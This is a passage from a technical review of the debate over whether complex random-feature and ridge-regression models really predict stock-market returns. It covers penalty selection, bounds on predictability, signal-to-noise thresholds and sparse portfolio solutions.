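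Elmore and Strauss (2025) similarly find a correlation of 97.5% between the 12-month average return and random-feature forecasts with a large penalty, and conclude that greater complexity brings no gain. If the intercept is unpenalised, the high correlation follows algebraically, because a large penalty shrinks the other coefficients towards zero and leaves a forecast close to the average return.

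Guo and colleagues' explanation is more convincing for the version with an intercept than for the original. Without an intercept, the correlation with the historical average is only 0.38, and the remaining alpha has a t-statistic of 1.88, just short of significance at the 5% level. Nagel's rule includes changes in predictor volatility, which the historical average does not. Kelly and Malamud object that this rule was distilled from their model after the fact and was not a strategy investors already had. This is a fair point about whether the complex model was useful for discovering the rule, but it doesn't show that the model learned the rule from 12 months of returns. The objection doesn't apply to the historical average, which was a standard benchmark long before their model.

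### Whether there is a signal

When the features have no relation to returns, every fitted slope is noise, and the best ridge penalty is infinite. For equal-variance features, this follows from the earlier formula δ = pσ²/r² as r² goes to zero, and Guo and colleagues prove a similar result for unequal variances. An infinite penalty sets every slope to zero, so a model with an intercept predicts the historical average. Without a penalty, the error still has a second descent, so double descent in return forecasts is not evidence of a signal.

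The converse does not hold, because the selected penalty can be very large even when a signal exists. Guo and colleagues select the penalty by training on 11 months and testing on the twelfth, which gives the largest allowed value in 48% of months. This figure is less informative than it seems, because the forecasts with no penalty and with an infinite penalty differ little compared with the noise in a single month's return. The return therefore usually falls above both forecasts or below both. If the forecast moves steadily from one to the other as the penalty grows, chance alone would make the infinite penalty the best choice in about half of all months.

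Guo and colleagues also paired the returns with randomly chosen blocks of predictors from other periods. The real predictors gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, no better than the average of the random blocks. This supports their view that the predictors add nothing, but the test has limited power because the version of the model they used has an intercept and already follows the historical average closely.

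*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (December 2025), which Kelly and Malamud wrote with Chen, reaches the opposite conclusion about the signal. It argues that poor forecasts can hide strong predictability. Its "limits-to-learning gap" is V, the average squared length of the weights on new inputs. The test error of a linear forecast is at least σ²(1 + V), because the signal error cannot be negative. It follows that σ² is at most the test error divided by 1 + V. If R² is the share of variance that the model explains on new data, then

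truly predictable share ≥ (R² + V)/(1 + V).

For example, if R² = −0.04 and V = 0.3, the bound is 0.2. The measured R² for US market returns is negative, but the paper concludes that at least 20% of their variance is predictable in principle. If so, an investor who knew the true relationship could earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.4, according to Nagel's formula.

The bound depends on how far R² is above −V, its average value when there is no signal. It also assumes that the noise has constant variance and is independent of the features, which is doubtful for stock returns. Suppose there is no signal, and half of all periods are calm, with a noise variance of 0.5 and V = 0.5, while the rest are volatile, with a noise variance of 1.5 and V = 0.1. The average noise variance is 1 and the average V is 0.3, but the fitted noise adds only 0.2 to the error, because the weights are large when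 the noise is small. R² is then −0.2, and the bound wrongly implies that about 8% of the variance is predictable. Nagel's account of the weights suggests that this pattern could arise in practice. Dividing returns by their recent volatility, as Malamud and colleagues do, should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

A signal can also exist but be too weak for a given fit to use. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, derives the signal-to-noise ratio at which ridge regression on random features has a lower squared error than always predicting zero. With unlimited features, the condition is

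target variance/σ² > (df₂/n)/(1 − df₂/n − m).

Here m is the average of (κ/(λ_i + κ))² over the directions, weighted by each direction's share of the target's variance. If the denominator is zero or negative, no signal is strong enough at that penalty. If the target's variance is spread evenly over infinitely many directions, the fit does not beat zero at any penalty.

In the long-tail design with n = 100 and a target in the strong directions, the required signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.10 without a penalty. It falls to 0.033 with a penalty of 90 and to 0.01 with a penalty of about 440. At a ratio of 0.01, the signal explains 1% of the variance, which is realistic for monthly returns. With no signal at all, predicting zero does better at every finite penalty, in agreement with Guo and colleagues.

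Laguerre's threshold rises when the relationship between predictors and returns changes. Adding random features also becomes less attractive, because a weaker signal in new data does more damage when there are more features. Laguerre uses the theory to choose a minimum penalty and reports that the resulting portfolios do much better than a strategy based on short-term reversals. This is some evidence for a usable signal, but it supports carefully penalised models rather than interpolation.

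### Sparse solutions with millions of candidates

A related study, *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (Afsharhajari and Li, first released in April 2026), compares two ways of choosing among exact fits. It builds portfolios from many individual stocks, using 180 months of data and up to 432 million candidate factors. One method picks the minimum-norm solution, and the other picks the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which needs at most 180 nonzero coefficients.

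With fewer candidates, the minimum-norm portfolio has the higher Sharpe ratio. As candidates are added, its Sharpe ratio largely levels off, while the sparse portfolio's keeps rising and finishes slightly higher, at an annualized 3.59 compared with 3.53. The sparse portfolio also has the lower pricing error. A very large set of candidates can therefore be useful even when the final model uses few of them, but a difference of 0.06 is too small to show that sparse solutions are generally better.

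These results don't settle the dispute about market timing, because data on thousands of stocks over 15 years contain far more information than 12 monthly returns of one index. Nagel accepts that models of many stocks may learn real patterns, and notes that such models performed much better with 360 months of data than with 12 in an earlier study by Didisheim and colleagues.
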